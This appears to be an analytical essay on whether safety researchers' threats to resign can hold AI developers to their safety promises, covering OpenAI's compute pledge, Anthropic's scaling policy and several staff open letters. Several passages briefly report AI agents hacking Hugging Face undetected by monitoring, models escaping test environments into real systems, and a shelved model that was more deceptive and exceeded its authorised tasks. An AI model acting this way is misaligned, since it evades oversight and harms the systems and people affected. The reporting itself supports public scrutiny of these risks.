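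Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026). Many employees were putting family homes and help for relatives first, while some were exploring donations worth millions, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026).

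A founder who has pledged most of her shares to charity may still worry about the share price. Suppose she has $10 billion in shares and has pledged 80% of them. If the price falls by 10%, she loses $200 million of her own money, and the causes she cares about lose $800 million. She may even mind the loss more than she would have without the pledge, because a billionaire has few personal uses for another $800 million, while a charity could do a great deal with it. If she plans to fund safety research, she could persuade herself that breaking a safety promise would do more good than harm by giving her more to donate.

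A pledge could still help with promises that affect the price only slightly, since it suggests that the founder wants something from the company besides personal wealth. It has less to do with whether researchers would resign, because the co-founders run Anthropic and the staff whose departure might restrain them haven't all made the same pledge.

Rivals can weaken the hold of vesting more directly by replacing the grants a researcher forfeits. In the worked example, the rival's $20 million covers 93% of what the researcher would otherwise lose. But if the new grant also vests over several years, she becomes dependent on the rival instead, and the new grant too would be worth less if the rival slowed down. If the rival later breaks a safety promise, she has to decide again whether to leave.

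Rivals are also likely to make their best offers to researchers who can improve their models. They have little reason to compensate someone for lost equity if that person wants to become a critic or test models for the public. Equity may therefore affect where researchers go more than whether they leave.

Donors could make it easier to leave for other kinds of work. After Kokotajlo gave up his claim to his shares, one reader offered to try to raise money to replace a substantial part of them. Fully compensating thirty researchers who each lost $21.5 million would cost $645 million, less than 0.3% of what Anthropic's staff equity was worth at the listing price. A fund like this would have to pay out only after an independent judge had found a breach, because otherwise it would also reward people who were leaving anyway. Anthropic's newly rich employees could afford to set one up, but they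 would be funding their colleagues' threat to leave, which could lower the value of their own shares if carried out.

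## What happened to the promises when researchers left

Some researchers have left AI developers over safety despite the money at stake. How the developers responded is evidence about L and T, the size and length of the developers' loss. A developer can leave the promise broken if the departures barely affect it, but if it badly needed the people who left, it should try hard to keep the rest, perhaps by restoring the promise they cared about.

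### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI never told its Superalignment team how it would count the 20% of computing power it had promised in July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports three possible readings from a person familiar with the team's work. The team might get 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

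In practice the team depended on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and the team's total allocation never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware.

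That share fits the loosest reading of the promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it could still have argued that it had three years left to deliver most of the computing power. Disbanding the team ended the promise, unless OpenAI meant to give the same computing power to other safety researchers.

Waiting would also have made the promise easier to keep. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and a fast-growing company soon has far more. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the whole promised amount would be less than 1% of its total by the fourth year. OpenAI gained most from refusing the team's requests early on, when the same chips made up a much larger share of that total.

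Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. (Another said the team had struggled from the start.) Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, although he didn't formally resign until May. According to Kahn's sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to win an argument over computing power. By May, OpenAI had managed without Sutskever for six months, so his resignation can't have been much of a threat.

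When Leike resigned too, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him publicly and agreed that safety work needed to keep improving. But they described a different approach, with more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members, of whom there were about 25. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that some of them could continue similar work in their new teams.

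The claim that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence left in 2024 also comes from Goldman's article. It is Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimate, given four months after he left the company himself. He estimated that the staff fell from about 30 people to about 16, a loss of 47%. Other counts suggest he was roughly right. By 21 May, Kahn had counted at least six departures of safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike. Goldman names eight people who left after those two, including the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. That makes at least 16 departures, slightly more than Kokotajlo's 14, but some of these people may not have belonged to the group he had in mind.

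The broken promise may not have been everyone's main reason for leaving. Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone, but he suspected others shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence and wasn't ready for it. He also told Goldman that the company had become less willing to let people publish research on the risks. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024 because he wanted to work on policy outside the industry and publish more freely. OpenAI then disbanded his team as well.

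Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Sutskever started another rival, Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Brundage moved into research and policy work outside the AI developers, where they could criticise OpenAI but not help a competitor build a better model.

OpenAI's later fortunes show little sign of a loss. Investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025, less than a year and a half after Leike resigned. If its executives thought the team's research would do little for the next few products, they may even have seen closing the team as a gain, because other teams could use its chips. L would then have been close to zero for many of the people who left, however much their work mattered to the public.

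The departures brought some concessions. OpenAI created a safety and security committee in May 2024, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. It also withdrew its threat to departing employees' shares within days of the first press report. None of these steps required close to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. In 2026, Tech Brew reported that Altman had told The New Yorker only that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

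### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause, so its staff didn't need a leak to find out. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Dario Amodei and the board unanimously approved the new policy, which committed the company to matching or surpassing competitors' safety efforts and allowed for a delay in development under narrower conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

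The old policy already had an escape clause, which thezvi quotes. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to reach that level.

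Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains why he spent a year pushing for the change. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next major thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or something almost as disruptive. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of such protection as "currently not possible".

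Karnofsky also thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good. The company's tests could no longer show that the risk from its models was low, but they couldn't prove it was high either. Other developers would probably treat the pause as a false alarm and an opportunity, and would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He didn't rule out ever pausing, but didn't believe he could specify in advance when it would be right.

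Karnofsky's account also describes a weakness in strict promises. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed a threshold, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think it had made any unreasonable decisions. A promise to pause after a dangerous test result takes effect only if somebody is willing to call the result dangerous. If the consequences are severe enough, everyone involved has a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation, and colleagues may never learn that the result could be interpreted differently.

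The old policy had nevertheless changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and they did so because everyone knew that the company had set the goal publicly and that its leaders supported it. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that the policy required for more capable models. Nobody had to threaten to resign. Fear of embarrassment and support from managers seem to have been enough for a goal that the company could reach at reasonable expense.

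Karnofsky hopes the same forces will work under the new policy, which sets public goals and requires regular reports on risk. Missing a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He acknowledges that people inside Anthropic debated whether this pressure would be as powerful as the threat of delaying a model. He also expects such policies to work mainly because some companies have "truly bought-in employees", whose good practices other companies then feel pressure to copy. The policy therefore relies heavily on employees' willingness to do the work rather than their readiness to leave.

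Employees who discussed the change publicly mostly defended it as a justified revision. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still had some force. Before the rewrite, Evan Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for Anthropic's commitment to pause were "very clear". Afterwards, he replied that he had been describing what the policy said, and had always argued that its value depended on governments turning it into regulation.

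Oliver Habryka, the commenter who had heard employees compare the policy to Ulysses' mast, called the change a meaningful breaking of a promise. Hubinger had once predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause, and Habryka had set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 its traders put the chance at about zero. Yet Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wanted the company to face consequences for having made the promise. A researcher who agrees with him may trust Anthropic less but has no reason to resign in order to bring back the old policy.

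Public comments probably exaggerate how much staff agreed. People with doubts had valuable shares and good relationships with colleagues to protect, and some of the senior employees who defended the policy had probably helped to write it. The change also required no immediate sacrifice from researchers who cared about safety, because it removed a promise about future models and left their daily work much the same. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gave a rather negative first reaction but found that Anthropic hadn't lowered its existing safeguards.

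Two departures from Anthropic that winter came too early to be reactions to the published policy. Mrinank Sharma, who led work on safeguards, resigned on 9 February, fifteen days before the new policy took effect. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* quotes his letter to colleagues, in which he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He may have known about the rewrite, since Karnofsky had been working on it for a year, but the concerns in his letter were much broader. VKTR's *A world in peril* also mentions Dylan Scandinaro, an AI safety researcher who left early in the year. He went to OpenAI to lead its preparedness work, which makes it unlikely that he left because he thought Anthropic was too lax.

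Without monthly resignation figures, we can't tell whether departures rose slightly after February. A large rise seems unlikely, because Anthropic was still attracting senior people from its rivals that summer. Publishing the change made q equal to 1 in the enforcement condition, but the company had also persuaded many of those who might have objected. If 25 of the 30 researchers in the earlier example accepted the explanation, only 5 would react, and the bound would be 1 × 5 × 0.2 × 4 = 4. That is a third of the bound for a secret breach with an even chance of discovery.

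Anthropic has since returned to part of what it once promised. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its original policy had committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if its safeguards fell behind. The November decision delays deployment, but a developer that pauses general release can still train more powerful models and use them internally.

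In the essay announcing the decision, Amodei wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers of a model that looks unsafe are "willing (or required) to hold it back." Anthropic was willing in November, but the old policy was supposed to restrain the company even when it was unwilling.

It is too early to know how much this pause will cost Anthropic or how long it will last. In April, thezvi promised to admit being wrong about the company if it paused for an extended period at real expense. Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

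### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 without accusing it of breaking any specific promise. The company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself.

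But when Axios interviewed him the next day, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what would happen next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, perhaps by skipping steps in overseeing the models. He also thought colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and made it easier to justify pushing ahead.

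Coxon left Anthropic after four months, with no shares, because his first would have vested after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which his criticism could have made less valuable. He therefore had financial reasons to stay and keep quiet, which makes his warning more believable. But his short time at Anthropic also suggests that the company lost little when he left. He was a capability researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and had presumably brought valuable experience from OpenAI, but few of Anthropic's projects can have depended on him so soon.

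MPR News reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation got in 2024. A researcher with a large audience can therefore harm a developer far more by speaking publicly than by depriving it of his work, even if he hasn't worked there long.

Colleagues made it difficult for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer. Within hours, Hubinger publicly said Coxon was right, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks said he was speaking for himself, not the company.

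Amodei said he agreed with most of Coxon's warning, but he also set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. To paddo, this showed that the two had never disagreed about the facts. If so, more publicity about the danger would do little to change Amodei's mind, because he already accepts that it is serious and thinks it is a reason for a careful company to stay at the frontier. Critics can embarrass a developer much more easily by showing that it broke a promise.

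Investors didn't seem to mind Coxon's resignation much. Ten weeks later, Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range. The price might have been higher without his posts, but any loss was too small to disrupt the listing.

### What else pushed developers that autumn

Both companies accepted more outside scrutiny after Coxon resigned, and OpenAI shelved a model. It is unclear how much his resignation contributed to these changes, because they also followed a summer of security incidents and came while the American government was pressuring developers.

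| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which return on 1 July |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI pauses its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and says it has improved its monitoring |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
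| 29 September | Developers sign the new commitments at the White House |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that staff from METR will work inside the company |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors |
| 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models |

OpenAI had started to change before Coxon said anything. In July, experts said the models behind the Hugging Face attack might have crossed one of the company's own red lines (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). A month later, OpenAI published a technical report showing that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it had since improved its monitoring, including by looking much more closely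 at the text in which its models reason through a task.

Anthropic had its own incident that summer. MPR News reports that the two companies announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both paused some tests while they added monitoring and safeguards. By then, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed the July letter on slowing AI development, so Coxon was not the first insider to tell executives that staff were worried.

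Poor test results are a more direct explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra than Coxon's resignation. According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Releasing such a model two months after the Hugging Face attack would have been risky even if nobody had resigned. Coxon's posts may have made a release look worse, but he had already left OpenAI, so the company couldn't have won him back by holding the model.

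Coxon's resignation could have had more influence on Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators into the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared the six METR employees to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The evaluators have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Coxon feared that a company under pressure would skip steps in overseeing its models. The arrangement addresses that fear because people whom Anthropic doesn't pay or manage might notice the skipped steps.

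But Anthropic had been testing outside review since at least February, when it published its new scaling policy. It announced the METR arrangement two weeks after the companies agreed at the White House to commission independent audits, and eleven days before it announced its filing for a stock-market listing. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire followed a month later. Coxon may have persuaded Anthropic to move sooner or to give METR more freedom, but both companies already had reasons to accept outside review.

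The Commerce Department had also used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market in June, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Losing two leading products for almost three weeks must have cost the company far more than losing one researcher. A company that had been through this might accept voluntary audits to avoid something worse.

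The effects of the incidents are especially hard to separate from those of the resignation because the incidents helped cause it. Coxon told Axios that the many recent cyber incidents had made the danger clear, and that he quit because models were becoming harder to monitor while companies were under pressure to win. If the incidents caused both his resignation and the companies' reforms, the reforms would have followed the resignation even if the resignation had no effect on them.

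Sharma's resignation in February is a rough comparison. Like Coxon, he warned publicly of disaster, but unlike Coxon, he did so when no AI system had recently broken into another company. Fifteen days later, Anthropic weakened its promise. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic gave METR access and eventually delayed its models. Two cases can't prove much, particularly since Sharma's letter was less critical of AI developers and Anthropic had nearly finished the new policy when he resigned. But they fit the idea that a resignation has more effect when recent events have already made executives, officials and the public nervous.

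Both companies also seem to have reacted to something they had in common. If Anthropic had changed course mainly because it feared losing more staff, OpenAI should have changed less, since nobody had just made a similar exit there. Yet OpenAI shelved a model before Anthropic delayed any, and it brought in outside assessors. Coxon criticised both companies, so bad publicity could have affected both, but the security incidents and the government are the simpler explanation for why two rivals became more cautious within a few months of each other.

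### How replaceable researchers are becoming

AI may soon make it easier for developers to do without the researchers who leave. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models and may be quite inaccurate, but even half that figure would be a large increase in six months.

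The effect on L depends on what happens to the work when a supervisor leaves. If Claude can take over 26% of it, the loss per person in the earlier example falls from 0.2 to 0.148. But AI could also increase the employer's loss when a researcher leaves. A researcher who used to do all her own work and now gives 26% of it to Claude has time to do 35% more in total. If nobody else can direct that larger amount of work, her employer loses 0.27 by alienating her. The table shows how much these assumptions matter, with thirty researchers and a 50% chance of discovery.

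| Effect of AI | L | T | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 4 | 12 |
| It replaces 26% of the lost work | 0.148 | 4 | 8.9 |
| It increases what each researcher can do by 35%, but can't work without them | 0.27 | 4 | 16.2 |
| It replaces 26% of the lost work and helps newcomers learn twice as fast | 0.148 | 2 | 4.4 |
| It replaces 90% of the lost work | 0.02 | 4 | 1.2 |

Researchers could therefore gain bargaining power for a while and then lose it quickly. At first, a few people who know how to direct large numbers of AI agents may be more valuable than ever. Once the agents need little direction, those people become as easy to replace as anyone else.

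Safety research has already moved some way in this direction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reported that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

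All ten failures were measurable, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. Much safety research has no such score. A researcher may have to decide whether a proposal is worth a year of work, or whether a model did well on a test because it is safe or only because it recognised the test.

AI models are worse at this kind of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored close to chance and one below it.

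With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would typically score within about five percentage points of 50%. So even the best model's 60% is only modest evidence that it had any judgement of this kind, and the newer models' lower scores don't prove that AI is getting worse. But the gap between 60% and 77% suggests that people were still considerably better at choosing what to work on.

A developer could therefore more easily replace a researcher who tests known fixes for known problems than one who decides which problems matter. This protects senior safety researchers more than junior ones, at least if the company values their judgement. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team suggests that a company may not. A developer that wants little more than good scores on a list of measurable failures could use AI agents to get them and dismiss the people with inconvenient opinions.

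Replacing researchers also removes witnesses. If AI agents do most of the testing, two people may see the results instead of five. In the earlier example, the chance that a breach comes out then falls from 41% to 19%. Combined with a loss of 0.148 per person, this reduces the bound from 7.3 to 3.4. Outside evaluators could replace some of the missing witnesses if developers let them see the results.

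Some people who hope that staff can restrain developers fear that time is short. One of them guessed in March 2026 that safety researchers would remain scarce for another 12 to 18 months. The timing is uncertain, and demand for people who can supervise AI agents may keep the best researchers scarce for longer. Researchers who expect to lose bargaining power have a reason to use it soon, and a developer that wants to break a promise has a reason to wait until they have lost it. For example, a breach worth 10 to the developer would be unprofitable while the bound is 12 but profitable once the bound has fallen to 8.9.

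This problem is greatest for promises about the most powerful models. A developer that promised to pause before AI could do all of its researchers' work would have to pause just as it was about to stop needing them, whereas it would still need them when it was due to keep a promise to test next month's model.

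## Whether researchers can act together

A researcher who resigns alone over a broken promise may give up millions of dollars, and her colleagues can usually cover her work until the developer replaces her. They can't do that if they leave with her. Suppose a training run needs at least eight people from a team of twelve. If five members resigned in the same week, the run would stop, but it could continue if they left over the course of a year and the developer replaced each one before the next left.

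Every researcher who cares about the promise would like her colleagues to threaten to leave. But she benefits from a kept promise whether or not she joins the threat, so she has a reason to let the others take the risk. Economists call this a collective action problem. If everyone reasons this way, nobody threatens to leave, and the developer can break its promise even though thirty people object.

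### How a pledge could help

Suppose a breach that everyone can see is worth 10 to a developer, and each resignation leaves a post empty for four periods, losing the developer 0.36 per period. The developer would go ahead if it expected six resignations, which would lose it 8.64, but would keep the promise if it expected seven, which would lose it 10.08. Suppose also that there are thirty researchers, and that resigning would cost each of them $2 million, but each would give up $5 million to see the promise kept.

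The researchers could sign a pledge to resign that takes effect only once seven people have signed. The table shows what one researcher gains or loses, in millions of dollars, if the developer gives in as soon as seven people have resigned or the pledge takes effect.

| Colleagues who resign or sign | She does nothing | She resigns | She signs the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer | 0 | −2 | 0 |
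| Six | 0 | +3 | +5 |
| Seven or more | +5 | +3 | +5 |

Resigning makes sense for a researcher only if exactly six colleagues resign too. If fewer do, she loses $2 million for nothing, and if more do, she could have kept her job and still got what she wanted. She loses nothing by signing the pledge if too few people join. If enough join and the developer gives way, nobody has to leave.

The developer might refuse, and the signers would then have to leave. If p is the chance that it gives in, the seventh signer's expected payoff is 5p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. She can therefore sign even if she thinks the developer will probably refuse.

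Some of the original problem remains, because an eighth signer takes on the same risk without changing the result. A higher threshold would make more signatures necessary, but it would also be harder to reach. If each of the thirty has an independent 10% chance of signing, the chance of at least seven signatures is only 3%. It rises to 39% if each has a 20% chance, and to 84% at 30%. With a threshold of twelve, that 84% would fall to 16%. A fairly small change in how willing people are to sign can decide whether the developer faces any threat, and people are more willing when they know their colleagues agree with them.

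A real pledge would need someone outside the company to keep the names secret until the threshold was reached, since managers could otherwise target the early signers one by one. Like the pledge described earlier, it would also need an independent judge and a penalty for signers who backed out.

### Four campaigns

AI company staff have usually relied on open letters, which are easier to organise than a binding pledge. The table compares four of them.

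| | Project Maven, 2018 | OpenAI, November 2023 | "We Will Not Be Divided", early 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Leave a Pentagon AI programme and never build weapons | Reinstate Sam Altman and replace the board | Refuse to let the Pentagon use AI for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human oversight | Support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development |
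| Target | Google's chief executive | OpenAI's board | The leaders of Google and OpenAI | The US government |
| Signers | More than 3,000, including dozens of senior engineers | More than 700 of about 770 staff, including top executives | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees | More than 1,300, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Threat to leave | None in the letter, but about a dozen people resigned | Yes, to join Microsoft | None in the letter, but at least one person resigned from OpenAI | None |
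| Result | Google did not renew the contract | Altman returned within five days | OpenAI tightened its limits on surveillance, and Google signed a Pentagon deal | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |

Only OpenAI's staff in 2023 made an explicit collective threat to leave, and they got almost everything they asked for.

### Project Maven

Google had a contract under Project Maven to help the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. The staff who protested in 2018 asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that the company would never build technology for war. They made up only about 4% of the workforce, but in June Google announced it would let the contract expire. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

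Google had fairly little money to lose by giving way. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although internal emails suggested it might lead to far larger ones. In the enforcement condition, G was small compared with the trouble that thousands of unhappy engineers could cause, even if few of them would have resigned.

The staff had less influence over the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Researchers can stop their own company from doing something, but other companies can still do it, which is a serious limitation if the researchers fear the technology itself.

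The safety promise that the protest won from Google also proved temporary, lasting less than seven years. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed the pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. Staff who wanted it back had to organise again.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday, 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, Microsoft had announced it would hire him. More than 700 employees then signed a letter warning that they might follow him unless the whole board resigned and Altman came back. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman. Altman returned that week, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

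Microsoft said it had jobs for all the staff and would match their pay, which removed much of the usual cost of resigning. If leaving cost the researcher in the earlier example nothing instead of $2 million, she would sign however small the chance of success. The staff could also move as a group and keep their colleagues, and Microsoft already had the computing power they needed.

Their main demand, Altman's return, was also simple. Everyone could see whether it had been met, so the board could not satisfy the staff with a committee or a vague concession. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead near that price if most of the company left.

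The threat may have been partly a bluff. Business Insider later reported that OpenAI employees had not really wanted to work at Microsoft. But the board could not safely test this, because if it had guessed wrong, there would have been almost no company left to oversee.

The staff showed considerable power, but they used it against the board, whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A board that believed this could in principle have shut down a dangerous project. After the revolt, any future board would know that its staff might leave if it tried.

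Employees who signed were not necessarily voting against safety. The board gave them no example of a broken safety promise, and OpenAI later said an outside law firm's review had found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety. Jan Leike, then co-lead of the Superalignment team, publicly called on the board to resign. He and others may have thought keeping OpenAI together was the safer choice.

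Still, staff made no comparable threat six months later, when Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded his team. No company had offered to hire everyone who objected. A demand for 20% of the company's computing power would have been much harder to check than a demand for Altman's return, and meeting it would have left less computing power for everyone else. Employees also had no share sale to save by defending the team. The conditions that made the 2023 threat strong are therefore likely to be missing when a developer breaks a safety promise, unless a rival offers to hire the objectors and their teams.

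### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Each developer had reason to fear that a rival would accept terms it refused, so the companies faced much the same problem as a researcher thinking of resigning alone.

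In the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided," Google and OpenAI employees accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked their leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic opposed, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

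But employees can't commit their executives by sharing their views with one another. Altman had said publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons. He was already negotiating his own deal, according to a report in The Atlantic relayed by the Ukrainian site Hvylya. OpenAI announced the deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees, a small fraction of its staff, had signed the letter by then or signed it soon afterwards.

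Three days later OpenAI changed the deal. The original contract, which OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new clauses barred anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Axios explains that the earlier wording had left open the use of purchased location data, browsing records and financial information. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

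These were improvements on paper, although the two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios described it. The word "intentionally" is also ambiguous. If an analyst searches a large set of purchased data for foreign spies and learns a lot about Americans in the process, a court might not count that as intentional surveillance.

The new clauses didn't cover weapons, the other half of the letter's demand. OpenAI's contract bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI argued that it had other protections, since it would run the models on its own cloud service and keep some of its staff involved. It said that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on the weapons themselves, which the deal doesn't allow.

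Staff deserve only part of the credit for the changes. OpenAI employees had publicly questioned the deal, but The Decoder reports that some customers were also cancelling their accounts and moving to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store. One sign that Altman was worried about his employees in particular is that he apologised to them first, in an internal post admitting that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and only later shared the post with the public.

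Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned over the deal, but OpenAI kept the contract. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI responded that she was not a researcher and did not lead its robotics engineering. The company was in effect telling outsiders that L was small in her case.

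More senior people were willing to help Anthropic in court. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief opposing the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They signed in a personal capacity and criticised the government, so they risked less with their employers than if they had threatened to leave.

The letter failed at Google. *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early May the company had signed a classified deal letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose". Eight years earlier, a letter with a similar demand had been enough to end Google's work on Project Maven, a much narrower agreement.

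### "Pacing the Frontier"

The open letter of July 2026 had more signers than "We Will Not Be Divided" and much more powerful ones. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the day it appeared, when it included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signers.

Support varied a lot between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These figures probably understate support among researchers, because the staff numbers include non-research staff such as salespeople and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people.

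The signers warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that progress. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

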